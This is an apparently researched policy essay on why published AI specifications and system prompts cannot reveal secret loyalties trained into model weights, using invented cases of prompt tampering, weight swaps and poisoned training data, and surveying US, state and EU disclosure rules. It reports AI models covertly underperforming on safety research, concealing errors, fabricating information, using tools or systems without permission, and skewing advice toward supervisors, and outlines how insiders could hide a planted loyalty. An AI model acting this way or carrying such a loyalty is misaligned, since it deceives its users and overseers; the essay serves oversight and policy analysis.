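# Why publishing AI specifications and system prompts does not reveal loyalties trained into the weights, and what could

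## Hidden loyalties and where a model's behaviour comes from

A hidden loyalty is a disposition that someone has deliberately put into an artificial intelligence (AI) model to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure. Many researchers prefer the term "secret loyalty". They call the actor the principal, which may be a person, a company or a state. The models are large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies and government departments now use them for programming, research and analysis.

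Anyone who depends on such an assistant has reason to ask whom it serves, and must judge mostly from documents. One is the specification, which some developers call a constitution, where the developer states how it intends the model to behave. Another is the system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's conversation to instruct the model. Neither contains the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. A loyalty can therefore be trained into the weights without appearing in either document.

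### How a developer builds an assistant

The work begins with pretraining. The developer collects a very large body of text, cuts it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. If θ stands for the weights, the simplest form of one training step is

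θ(new) = θ(old) − η · g

where g is the gradient, which measures how the prediction error on a batch of text would change if each weight changed a little, and η is a small step size. A frontier model goes through trillions of tokens in this way. The result is good at continuing text and poor at being an assistant. As an explainer from the technical publisher O'Reilly points out, the material at this stage consists of downloaded websites, articles and documents, with few conversations among them, so the model has not learned to answer questions.

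In post-training, the developer shows the model example conversations and adjusts the weights so that the example answers become more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training uses different material from earlier training, but each step still makes small changes to the same weights.

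Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity* that programmers write explicit instructions for a conventional program, whereas a frontier model learns its behaviour from patterns in data. Security tools can flag a malicious change to a program's code, but malicious training examples leave no obvious trace in the finished weights.

Once training stops, the developer saves the weights as a file and copies it to its servers. When a customer asks a question, the serving software puts the system prompt in front of it and adds markers that separate the operator's words from the customer's. The model then extends this text token by token. A filter, often a smaller model, may block the request or the reply. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, can also steer its model by changing the numbers it computes while running, as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mentions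 in passing.

An operator may also switch on an adapter, a small set of additional weights that modifies the effect of the main ones. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) kept one copy of a model's weights on one graphics processor and used it in two roles. With the adapter off, the model acted as the teacher and read a constitution before each question. With the adapter on, it acted as the student, which never saw a system prompt in training and learned from the teacher's scores. Any character the student acquired was stored in the adapter, so someone who inspected only the main weights would have found no change.

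A model's weights can hold a lot that leaves no trace in its system prompt. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its core values that was not in the system prompt (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution. It runs to over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the model's published system prompt. The document Weiss found was benign and the model could recite it, but a model can also have a disposition without any text to recite.

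### What the specification does

A specification enters a model as training material, like everything else the model learns. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one procedure for training an open model on a constitution. The researchers had a Claude model write documents describing the constitution's rules in various settings, and trained the open model on them. They then generated questions to which one of the rules applies, and had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b answer them with the constitution in its context. They kept only the answers whose content and reasoning agreed with the constitution, removed the constitution from the context, and trained on these questions and answers mixed with mathematics and programming problems. Finally, the model went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning, in which it answered further questions and was rewarded according to another Claude model's check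 of each answer against the constitution.

The constitution served first as subject matter, then as a guide for writing the example answers, and then as a set of grading criteria. The model never executes it as a program. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this in Anthropic's case. They describe their document as crucial to training, but warn that Claude's behaviour may depart from it, call their training methods "imperfect and imprecise", and reject the idea of a fixed set of rules to be "mechanically applied". They wrote it for Anthropic's general-access models, and say that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

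Training can improve a model's behaviour in situations that the training material does not show. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that training a model on a small set of chat transcripts, in which it advises a user on an ethical dilemma, eliminated misbehaviour on a test where the model faces the dilemma itself and acts through software tools. The result surprised the researchers because the transcripts contained no tool use. It also suggests that nobody can tell from a set of examples alone how widely they will affect a model's behaviour.

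The training step processes examples in the same way whether or not they came from the specification. A batch written to teach honesty and a batch written to favour somebody's company both produce gradients that change the same weights. The published specification describes only the first batch, so readers cannot use it to determine whether the model was also trained on the second.

### What counts as a hidden loyalty

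In 2026 Kwon and colleagues published a research agenda, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. They define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought's short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that someone must have caused this intentionally.

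The definition excludes a model that develops strange goals by accident, because it has no principal. It also excludes a model whose specification openly tells it to put its developer first. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open allegiances, because people can see them and object. Intent is the hardest condition to apply from outside. The agenda cites a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions, and observers could not tell from the behaviour alone whether anyone had intended it.

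The agenda sorts hidden loyalties along two dimensions, both matters of degree. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty operates. At the narrow end, a single trigger chosen by the attacker activates it, and at the broad end, the model's continuous reading of the context does. Action breadth is how much freedom the model has in serving its principal, from taking one action fixed in advance to doing whatever it judges useful.

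| | One action, fixed in advance | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a trigger** | On seeing a code phrase, the model adds a particular flaw to the software it is writing | On seeing a code phrase, the model helps the principal in any way the task allows |
| **Active in any context** | The model recommends the principal's product whenever a customer could use one | The model looks for chances to help the principal in every task, and passes up those that would look suspicious |

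Banerjee and Aarne similarly distinguish basic backdoors, which a trigger activates and which are already feasible, from sophisticated loyalties, in which a model schemes for its principal on its own initiative. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for sophisticated loyalties, but that models might acquire both in the near future. They also observe that the same method of attack may produce either result, depending on the model's ability. Data that gives today's model a crude bias could therefore give a more capable successor a strategy, and an auditor who has seen only crude examples should be slow to conclude that the technique can produce nothing more sophisticated.

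### Who might want one

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and that the possibility of refusal has limited what a small group can do. An AI workforce that answers to one person would remove that limit. They consider an executive at a leading AI company the most likely principal, but also name government officials, senior employees and foreign adversaries as possibilities.

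Their scenario depends on AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote. They thought that secretly inserting a loyalty into a prominent model would have been very difficult then, because it took a lot of technical work and colleagues would have noticed. Automated AI research would change this, since a chief executive could give the work to AI systems and need no human accomplice. One generation of loyal models could then train the same loyalty into the next. Models already help to train models. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to construct training data.

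Banerjee and Aarne rank the possible attackers differently. They put nation states first, because of their resources and record of sabotage, and rate insiders as moderately likely. They define an insider as anyone with legitimate access to training or deployment, from an engineer to a chief executive. Although they rank insiders below nation states, they single out executives for scrutiny because senior people can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

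If a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a model, the developer is also a victim and its records are useful evidence, but if the chief executive did it, he or she may control those records. Whichever ranking is right, a regulator or buyer who wants to check for both possibilities cannot rely on what the developer says.

### What an outsider has to establish

To conclude that a deployed model serves whom its documents say, someone outside the company needs four claims to be true:

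1. The documents state the intended allegiance, fully and for the model in question.
2. The served system uses the declared weights and the declared prompt, with no undeclared adjustments.
3. Those weights came from the declared run, meaning the training run that the developer says produced the model: its starting weights, code, data, order, random seeds and settings.
4. Nothing in that run installs another allegiance.

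Publication, which some laws now partly require, helps mainly with the first. The others need evidence about machines, files and data, and they depend on one another. For example, proof that a particular training run produced a particular weights file is of little use to a customer whose questions are answered using a different file.

Verifying that a model's weights came from the training run its developer declared does not rule out that the run trained in a hidden loyalty. An accountant can match every payment in a ledger to a receipt, and one of the payments may still be a bribe. An inaccurate declaration does not prove that the model has a hidden loyalty either, because the developer may have restarted the run after a hardware fault and forgotten to record it.

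Four invented cases help distinguish these claims. Suppose a developer called Corvane sells an assistant, Tern, to public bodies that use it to compare bids for contracts. In each case, someone wants Tern to favour Orrin, a company that one of Corvane's founders owns.

**Case A: an undisclosed instruction.** An insider adds a few lines to the text that Tern receives before each conversation. Corvane's published system prompt omits them. The weights are the approved ones, so the allegiance lies in the system around the model, and the insider can remove it as quickly as they added it. The insider need not even request favouritism. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports tests on eight frontier models that varied only two sentences of the system prompt, which told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor. The models shifted their investment recommendations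 towards the supervisor's personal interests, even when instructed to be objective.

In Case B, evaluators examine and approve Tern, and an insider then replaces the weights file on the servers with another version, trained separately to favour Orrin. The claim about the served system is again false, though the published prompt may be complete. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about such swaps than about cruder tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because cruder tampering leaves visible marks or makes the model abruptly worse. A competently trained substitute can avoid both signs of tampering.

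**Case C: undeclared training steps.** The insider acts earlier, secretly adding training to the run before anyone evaluates the model. Corvane's account of the run omits this training, so it misstates where the weights came from. The evaluators test and approve the altered weights, and Corvane serves exactly those weights. Comparing the served file with the approved file reveals no difference, because both contain the alteration.

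**Case D: a loyalty in the declared data.** Corvane trains Tern on exactly the data it declares, in the declared order, and serves the resulting weights with the published prompt. The data includes poisoned examples, which someone inserted to give the model a behaviour that Corvane has not declared. Everyone who signed the documents may have been honest. The culprit might be an outsider, since pretraining draws heavily on public text that anyone can add to. However, Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider cannot control whether the examples survive filtering or have the intended effect. Post-training data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them.

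## What companies must publish and what those duties leave out

A public body thinking of buying Tern would probably start with Corvane's documents, since they are easy to collect and can be read without special equipment. How much it finds depends on where Corvane sells, how much computing power it used to train the model and how large the company is. Almost all the legal duties to disclose took effect after July 2025, and some have yet to begin. Lawmakers wrote them mainly to address political bias and catastrophic accidents, so only parts of them concern whom a model serves.

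### Federal procurement in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It directs agency heads to buy only large language models built according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

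The order tells the White House budget office to let vendors show that they are open about such judgments by disclosing a model's "system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". It also tells the office to avoid requiring "specific model weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable", so an agency could still ask for weights in an unusual case.

A version of Tern that steers contracts to Orrin is not politically biased, so the neutrality principle barely applies to it. An agency could argue that the model violates the truth-seeking principle, which includes objectivity. But the order's provision on disclosing prompts and specifications covers ideological judgments, so a vendor could comply fully without mentioning a commercial loyalty.

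The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for buyers on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) says an agency buying a language model must request four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary "card" about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that breach the principles. The system prompt appears only in a longer list of optional requests, for agencies whose planned use calls for more assurance. Those agencies can also ask about training steps that affect accuracy, the results of bias tests, any training done outside the United States and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. Neither list includes the specification, although the order mentions it.

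One optional request could help expose a hidden loyalty. Agencies often buy models through resellers, and they may ask a reseller to disclose the system prompts, filters and further training it has added. An honest answer would reveal an instruction like the one in Case A, if the reseller knew about it. According to the memorandum, what an agency can learn through a reseller depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

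The requests carry some contractual force. The budget office advises agencies to make them material to eligibility and payment, and a vendor that loses its contract for noncompliance must pay for decommissioning the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own contracts that May. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not cover national security systems, which fall under other policies.

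### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws based on a common template. The first was California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) described it as a new baseline for transparency. The law covers "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

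*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. According to the copy of the statute in the legal database AGORA, the report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to publish a specification or a system prompt. Corvane could meet the intended-use requirement by stating, truthfully, that Tern is intended for comparing bids.

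Large developers must also publish, and comply with, a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. One of its ten required topics comes close to hidden loyalties. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Because this includes internal parties, a company that guards only against outside hackers has not covered the topic.

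The clause still has gaps that the insider in Corvane could use. It concerns modifications that nobody authorised, and a chief executive may have the power to authorise almost anything. Someone who slips poisoned examples into an approved dataset never changes the weights directly, because the approved training run does that. The statute does not define "unreleased". If the word means weights that the public cannot download, the clause covers a model such as Tern throughout its life. If it means weights not yet in service, the clause no longer applies by the time of the swap in Case B. On either reading, the public gets a description of the practices but no record of who changed what.

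The law's definition of harm narrows its reach further. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, largely unsupervised criminal conduct or a model that escapes control. A developer must report an unauthorised modification of its weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Corvane could discover that someone had swapped Tern's weights and that the substitute had misdirected millions in public contracts, without having to report the incident to the state. A more sophisticated loyalty might have to be reported, because developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

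The law's ban on false statements is similarly limited to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their compliance with the framework. If a specification falsely described whose interests the model serves, the ban would usually not apply, though general rules against deceptive business practices might. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could still consult them. The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty the state's attorney general can seek at $1 million per violation.

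New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law. The statute, published on the New York State Senate's website as *Transparency requirements* (2026), contains the same clause on modifying weights as California's. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of how they approach it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York also requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and allows its Department of Financial Services to make rules under the act. The department might therefore specify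 how much detail a company must give about the security of its weights.

The New York State Legislature's bill amending the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more, and a publicly traded one must list holders of 50% or more. A regulator could use this list to work out who might want a model to be loyal to them. In the invented case, the filing would show the founder's stake in Corvane if it met the threshold, but someone would have to search company registers to find the founder's ownership of Orrin.

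On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, and the state has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). But an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

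Illinois, the third state with such a law according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), has gone further by requiring outside audits. Beginning in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) called this the only third-party audit requirement in any US AI law. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and must assess the company's internal controls. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

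An Illinois auditor could therefore check whether Corvane actually has the controls over its weights that its published framework describes. That would make a secret change harder, especially for an engineer acting alone. But the audit measures compliance with the act, and the act does not require anyone to trace a model's weights to a training run or search the training data for a loyalty, so a company could pass while serving any of the four versions of Tern.

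### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires more of the relevant documents, but most go to regulators rather than the public. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice or by other means.

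The code's transparency chapter (listed in AGORA as *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*) covers nearly all providers of general-purpose models. Signatories agree to document each model and keep the documentation up to date. The AI Act annexes on which the chapter is based require a description of the training process and of the type and origin of the data, and a separate duty requires providers to publish a summary of the training content. Few other disclosure duties cover training at all. But a developer can meet these with a general description, and a few hundred poisoned examples would not change a truthful account of where billions of documents came from.

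The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk". Training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, is enough to put it in this class. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to include a specification in the Model Report they send to the EU's AI Office. The specification must set out the principles the model is intended to follow, how the model should rank different principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. Signatories must also provide the system prompt. No American instrument described above requires both documents.

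The measure refers to "the system prompt" as though each model had only one. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a brief for the research centre GovAI, argues that companies must supply the prompts for all their own products that use the model, including websites, mobile apps and the interface other developers use to access it. Chan's example is Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its chat prompt included an instruction to take a non-partisan view of some political questions, but its prompt for outside developers did not. A regulator who saw only the chat prompt would have misunderstood what business customers were using.

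Even this broad reading leaves out the prompts that other companies add when they build on a model. Chan thinks the code does not generally require these prompts, because a provider cannot foresee what its customers will write. If Corvane had built Tern on another company's model, the AI Office would receive that company's prompts but not Corvane's.

Chan also argues that a specification need only cover behaviour that significantly affects systemic risk, because its purpose is to help the AI Office judge whether a company's precautions are adequate. A loyalty that favoured one bidder in local procurement would rarely reach that level, but one that manipulated large numbers of people might, because harmful manipulation is among the risks the code lists. This is one researcher's interpretation, not a ruling by the AI Office.

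The brief suggests inexpensive ways to find omissions. Officials could compare a specification with the company's advertising, its safety framework and the tests it chose to run. For instance, a company that tests its model for flattery presumably intends the model not to flatter. Officials could also compare the submitted prompts with those users have extracted from the live product. A large mismatch would suggest an undisclosed instruction, as in Case A. This comparison would not help with Cases B to D, where the prompt is genuine.

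### What developers publish by choice

Beyond these duties, each company decides what to publish. Chan wrote in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, another 2026 GovAI piece, that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published specifications so far. Google DeepMind had published rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, but Chan could not tell whether they still applied to the company's models.

A published specification does not always make clear how the company used it on a given model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention constitutional training. The card instead emphasised reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. Anthropic's full constitution came out two months later, so an auditor assessing an older model would have to ask which text applied to it and at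 what stage.

Fewer companies publish their system prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded the disclosures of eight developers, and six had disclosed no prompts for their leading systems: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Anthropic had published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes, but the published text did not apply to its developer interface and left out the descriptions of the tools Claude could use. The instructions in those descriptions can influence what the model looks up and whom it consults.

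xAI had gone furthest. It published the prompts for several Grok products on the software-sharing site GitHub, including text it inserted for customers of its developer interface. The company started doing so after two incidents in which someone changed a prompt without authorisation. In July 2025 Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts, and xAI again blamed unauthorised changes.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) uses the GitHub record to trace what xAI did next. Within a week, xAI deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, added a similar one, deleted a passage on Grok's humour and added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Outsiders could see that xAI had thought this last instruction necessary, which is useful evidence about allegiance, but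 they could not tell from it why Grok might have deferred to Musk or whether the instruction worked.

The incident also shows that a published safety framework can omit the relevant risk. Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 described no measures to prevent unauthorised prompt changes, although such a change had caused a scandal the month before.

Most companies still keep their prompts confidential, and many tell their models not to reveal them. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that companies have some legitimate reasons for this, such as protecting proprietary methods and making safeguards harder to get around. These reasons are weaker when the reader is a regulator bound to secrecy. A large buyer that cannot get a prompt published may still be able to see it under a confidentiality agreement.

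Models that a company uses only internally are the least visible. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the published prompts are for consumer products. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and need not describe whom the model serves. Internal models deserve more attention because a loyalty in one could pass to the products it helps to train, even if the company has properly documented those products.

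Some of these gaps would be easy to narrow. Chan proposes that safety frameworks describe how a developer intends to audit its training data for secret loyalties, and who is responsible for making sure that models follow the specification. A company could adopt both proposals without publishing any weights or data. None of the state laws described here specifically requires either disclosure.

### Proposals before Congress

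Congress has not passed a law that would fill the gaps. In July 2026 DLA Piper described a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would hire federally licensed independent organisations to carry out audits. Virginia has enacted a law requiring state officials to study a similar arrangement.

The publication Transformer compared three newer federal proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would impose no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

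On-site evaluators could in principle examine training records, data and weights that no company would publish. How useful they were against hidden loyalties would depend on whether the final law gave them access to this material and required them to look for an undisclosed principal. Evaluators whose job was to test finished models for dangerous abilities could work on site for years without any reason to examine the training data.

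### The instruments compared

The table shows which existing instruments provide information relevant to each of the four claims an outsider has to establish. An entry means the instrument provides some such information, which may fall well short of proof.

| Instrument | The documents state the intended allegiance | The served system uses the declared weights and prompt | The weights came from the declared run | Nothing in the run installs another allegiance |
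|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US procurement order and guidance** | A model, system or data card; the prompt if the agency asks | Resellers' own changes, if the agency asks | At most a summary of training | Results of bias tests, if the agency asks |
| **California SB 53** | Intended uses and restrictions | A description of weight security | The same description | Assessments of catastrophic risk only |
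| **New York RAISE Act** (from 2027) | As in California, plus major owners, filed with the state | As in California, in more detail | As in California, in more detail | As in California |
| **Illinois act** (audits from 2028) | As in California | A yearly audit of compliance and internal controls | The same audit, without tracing the weights to a run | As in California |
| **EU code, Transparency Chapter** | General documentation of the model | Nothing | A description of the training process | The type and origin of the data |
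| **EU code, Measure 7.1** | The specification and prompt, sent to the AI Office | The prompt, without proof that it is in use | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Voluntary specifications and prompts** | Specifications from OpenAI and Anthropic; some prompts from Anthropic and xAI | Published prompts, without proof that they are in use | Nothing | Nothing |

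## Why accurate documents can accompany a disloyal model

Suppose Corvane published everything that any of these laws and codes asks for, and every word was true. A public body buying Tern would still not know whether the assistant favours Orrin, because the documents do not settle how Tern answers. Leaving aside filters and other machinery around the model, its reply depends on three things:

reply = f(θ, p, x)

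Here θ is the weights, p is the system prompt plus any other text the operator adds, and x is the customer's conversation. The argument has five steps.

1. A specification records what the company says it intends. It is not an input to f, though the company may have used it in training to arrive at θ.
2. A published prompt tells the public what p is, provided it is the text really in use. It gives no information about θ.
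3. Many different sets of weights fit the same specification and prompt. Two versions of Tern could give identical answers to every question that Corvane's staff ever tried, and differ only when Orrin's bid comes within 2% of the cheapest.
4. Training does not choose between these versions by consulting the specification. It produces whatever weights the examples, their order and the random seed lead to, and the examples may include some that nobody declared.
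5. Honest staff can therefore publish a true specification and a true prompt for a model that serves someone else.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one explanation. A specification leaves much about a model open, since it runs to tens of thousands of words at most and a large model has billions of weights. A truthful description of the topics in the training data would not settle the rest either. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on research in which models picked up traits, ranging from a fondness for owls to violent tendencies, from text that other models had generated, although the text never referred to those traits. The researchers could not fully explain how the traits had passed from one model to another.

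### Three failures that look alike

A model may depart from its documents because a document is false, because training failed to produce the intended behaviour, or because an insider sabotaged the model. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an investigator has to tell them apart.

| | Who knew the document was wrong | Is there a hidden principal? | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False document** | Whoever approved it | Possibly | Fraud liability and whistleblowers |
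| **Missed training** | Nobody, until the behaviour appeared | No | Testing and incident reports |
| **Sabotage** | The insider and any accomplices | Yes | Controls and records covering prompts, data and weights |

If Tern ranks Orrin first slightly too often, Corvane's management may have ordered it. The public text used in pretraining may have contained a lot of flattering coverage of Orrin, which taught the model the preference without anyone intending it. Or an engineer may have added a few hundred training examples. Tern's rankings could be the same in each case.

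Training often fails to have its intended effect, as developers themselves report. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's May 2026 experiment with advice transcripts suggests that training can also affect behaviour more broadly than developers expect.

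Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released that June, reports how often Mythos 5 disclosed that it was an AI when an operator had given it a human persona. Anthropic's rule is that Claude should never deny being an AI to a user, even under such a persona. When test users asked fairly directly, Mythos 5 acknowledged being an AI in 99% of cases. In a harder set, where the operator insisted more strongly on the persona and users probed indirectly, for instance by asking the supposed professional to verify their credentials or commit to a meeting in person, it did so in only 58%. Failing to volunteer the fact is milder than denying it, but Anthropic had stated a clear aim and trained towards it, and still got very different results in two versions of the same situation.

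More serious departures followed in the summer of 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which internal models had reportedly concealed errors, fabricated information or used tools without permission, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026).

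Some departures resemble what a hidden loyalty might produce. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) lists several recent cases, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research. An outsider who saw only that a model did worse on one kind of task might reasonably suspect that someone had arranged it. But N8 Programs looked at the motives the models expressed and found no typical malicious schemer. Some models seemed to be acting on misguided scruples.

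These cases do not mean that most models behave badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought that most current language models were pretty well aligned, though he was very worried about future ones. But even a low rate of unexplained behaviour makes disloyalty harder to investigate. A regulator who treated every departure from a specification as a sign of disloyalty would accuse many honest companies, and an insider who plants a preference can expect colleagues to mistake it for another quirk of training.

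### The case for publishing prompts and specifications

In May 2025 xAI's Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI apologised, blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt. The episode prompted AI Futures, a group of forecasters, to publish *Make The Prompt Public* that same month, an essay that states the case for disclosure well.

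According to the essay, somebody who wants to bias a model quickly will do it in the prompt, because changing a prompt takes minutes and training takes weeks or months. When asked, Grok said that someone had added an instruction to accept the "white genocide" account as real and to reflect it even in answers to unrelated queries. If prompts are public, people can see such an instruction and judge the company for it. The essay acknowledges in its notes that Grok may have invented this explanation, and that the instruction may have arrived through a peripheral tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not have revealed it.

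AI Futures concedes that changing the prompt is only the easy way to bias a model. A company with a long-term plan to manipulate public opinion could instead fine-tune the model to do it, which would be subtler than Grok's outbursts and would get around any rule on prompt transparency. The essay therefore recommends publishing the specification as well, but not the whole training process, which it considers impractical for companies to release and for outsiders to sort through.

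The forecasters expect the wording of specifications to matter more as models become more powerful. In their war games, the outcome of some crises depended on whether a specification required the model always to obey the company's chief executive, or to follow the company only when a decision had gone through normal procedures and was ethical and legal. If the text is public, people can object to a dangerous clause before the company trains a powerful model on it. The essay would allow companies to redact hazardous material, such as a list of weapon-making techniques, if they explained the redaction and outside experts confirmed that nothing else was hidden. It also argues that a single large market could force disclosure worldwide by requiring it.

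According to AI Futures, ordinary corporate law covers the case of a company that publishes one specification and trains on another. Food companies could lie about calories and banks about the safety of deposits, yet most companies are honest about most things, because regulators, investors, journalists and customers punish an explicit lie more harshly than silence. A chief executive who wanted a model trained on a secret specification would need the alignment team's cooperation. A member of the team would report the order and collect a reward, and the company would face charges of securities fraud at the least. AI Futures wanted legislation to protect such whistleblowers, and pointed to a proposal by Senator Chuck Grassley.

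This argument is strong against the case where a company publishes a false document. Publication creates legal liability, because a company that publishes nothing has told no lie that anyone could prosecute. It also gives employees a text to compare with what they see at work. How well the argument applies to sabotage depends on how many people know about the sabotage.

### Who would report it

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that each person who knows of a scheme has an independent chance q of reporting it. If n people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

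1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, each person's independent chance of exposing a scheme they know about, is 10%, a scheme known to 30 people has a 96% chance of coming out, and one known to five has a 41% chance. These figures are only illustrative, and real colleagues influence each other, but they show that whistleblowing protects best against large conspiracies, which training a model on a secret specification used to require.

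**A lone insider** doesn't have to fear being reported by a colleague. If one engineer at Corvane slips poisoned examples into an approved dataset, nobody else knows, so n is zero. The threat of a fraud charge is also weak, because fraud generally requires a knowingly false statement, and everyone who signed Tern's specification believed it. The engineer has probably broken other laws, but a prosecutor would first have to learn of the act.

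Publishing prompts constrains a lone insider who acts by changing the prompt, if the company generates the public copy automatically from the live system. If someone copies the text by hand, the insider can change the live prompt without changing the public copy, as in Case A. Readers are then reassured by a false copy, though the company did not intend to mislead them.

**A small group** runs a greater risk of exposure, though less than the arithmetic implies. Its organiser would choose people likely to keep quiet, which lowers q. The group can also divide the work so that few members understand it. A contractor asked to write 200 sample bid comparisons in which Orrin offers the best value may see nothing odd. Each training task that AI systems take over from staff also removes a possible witness.

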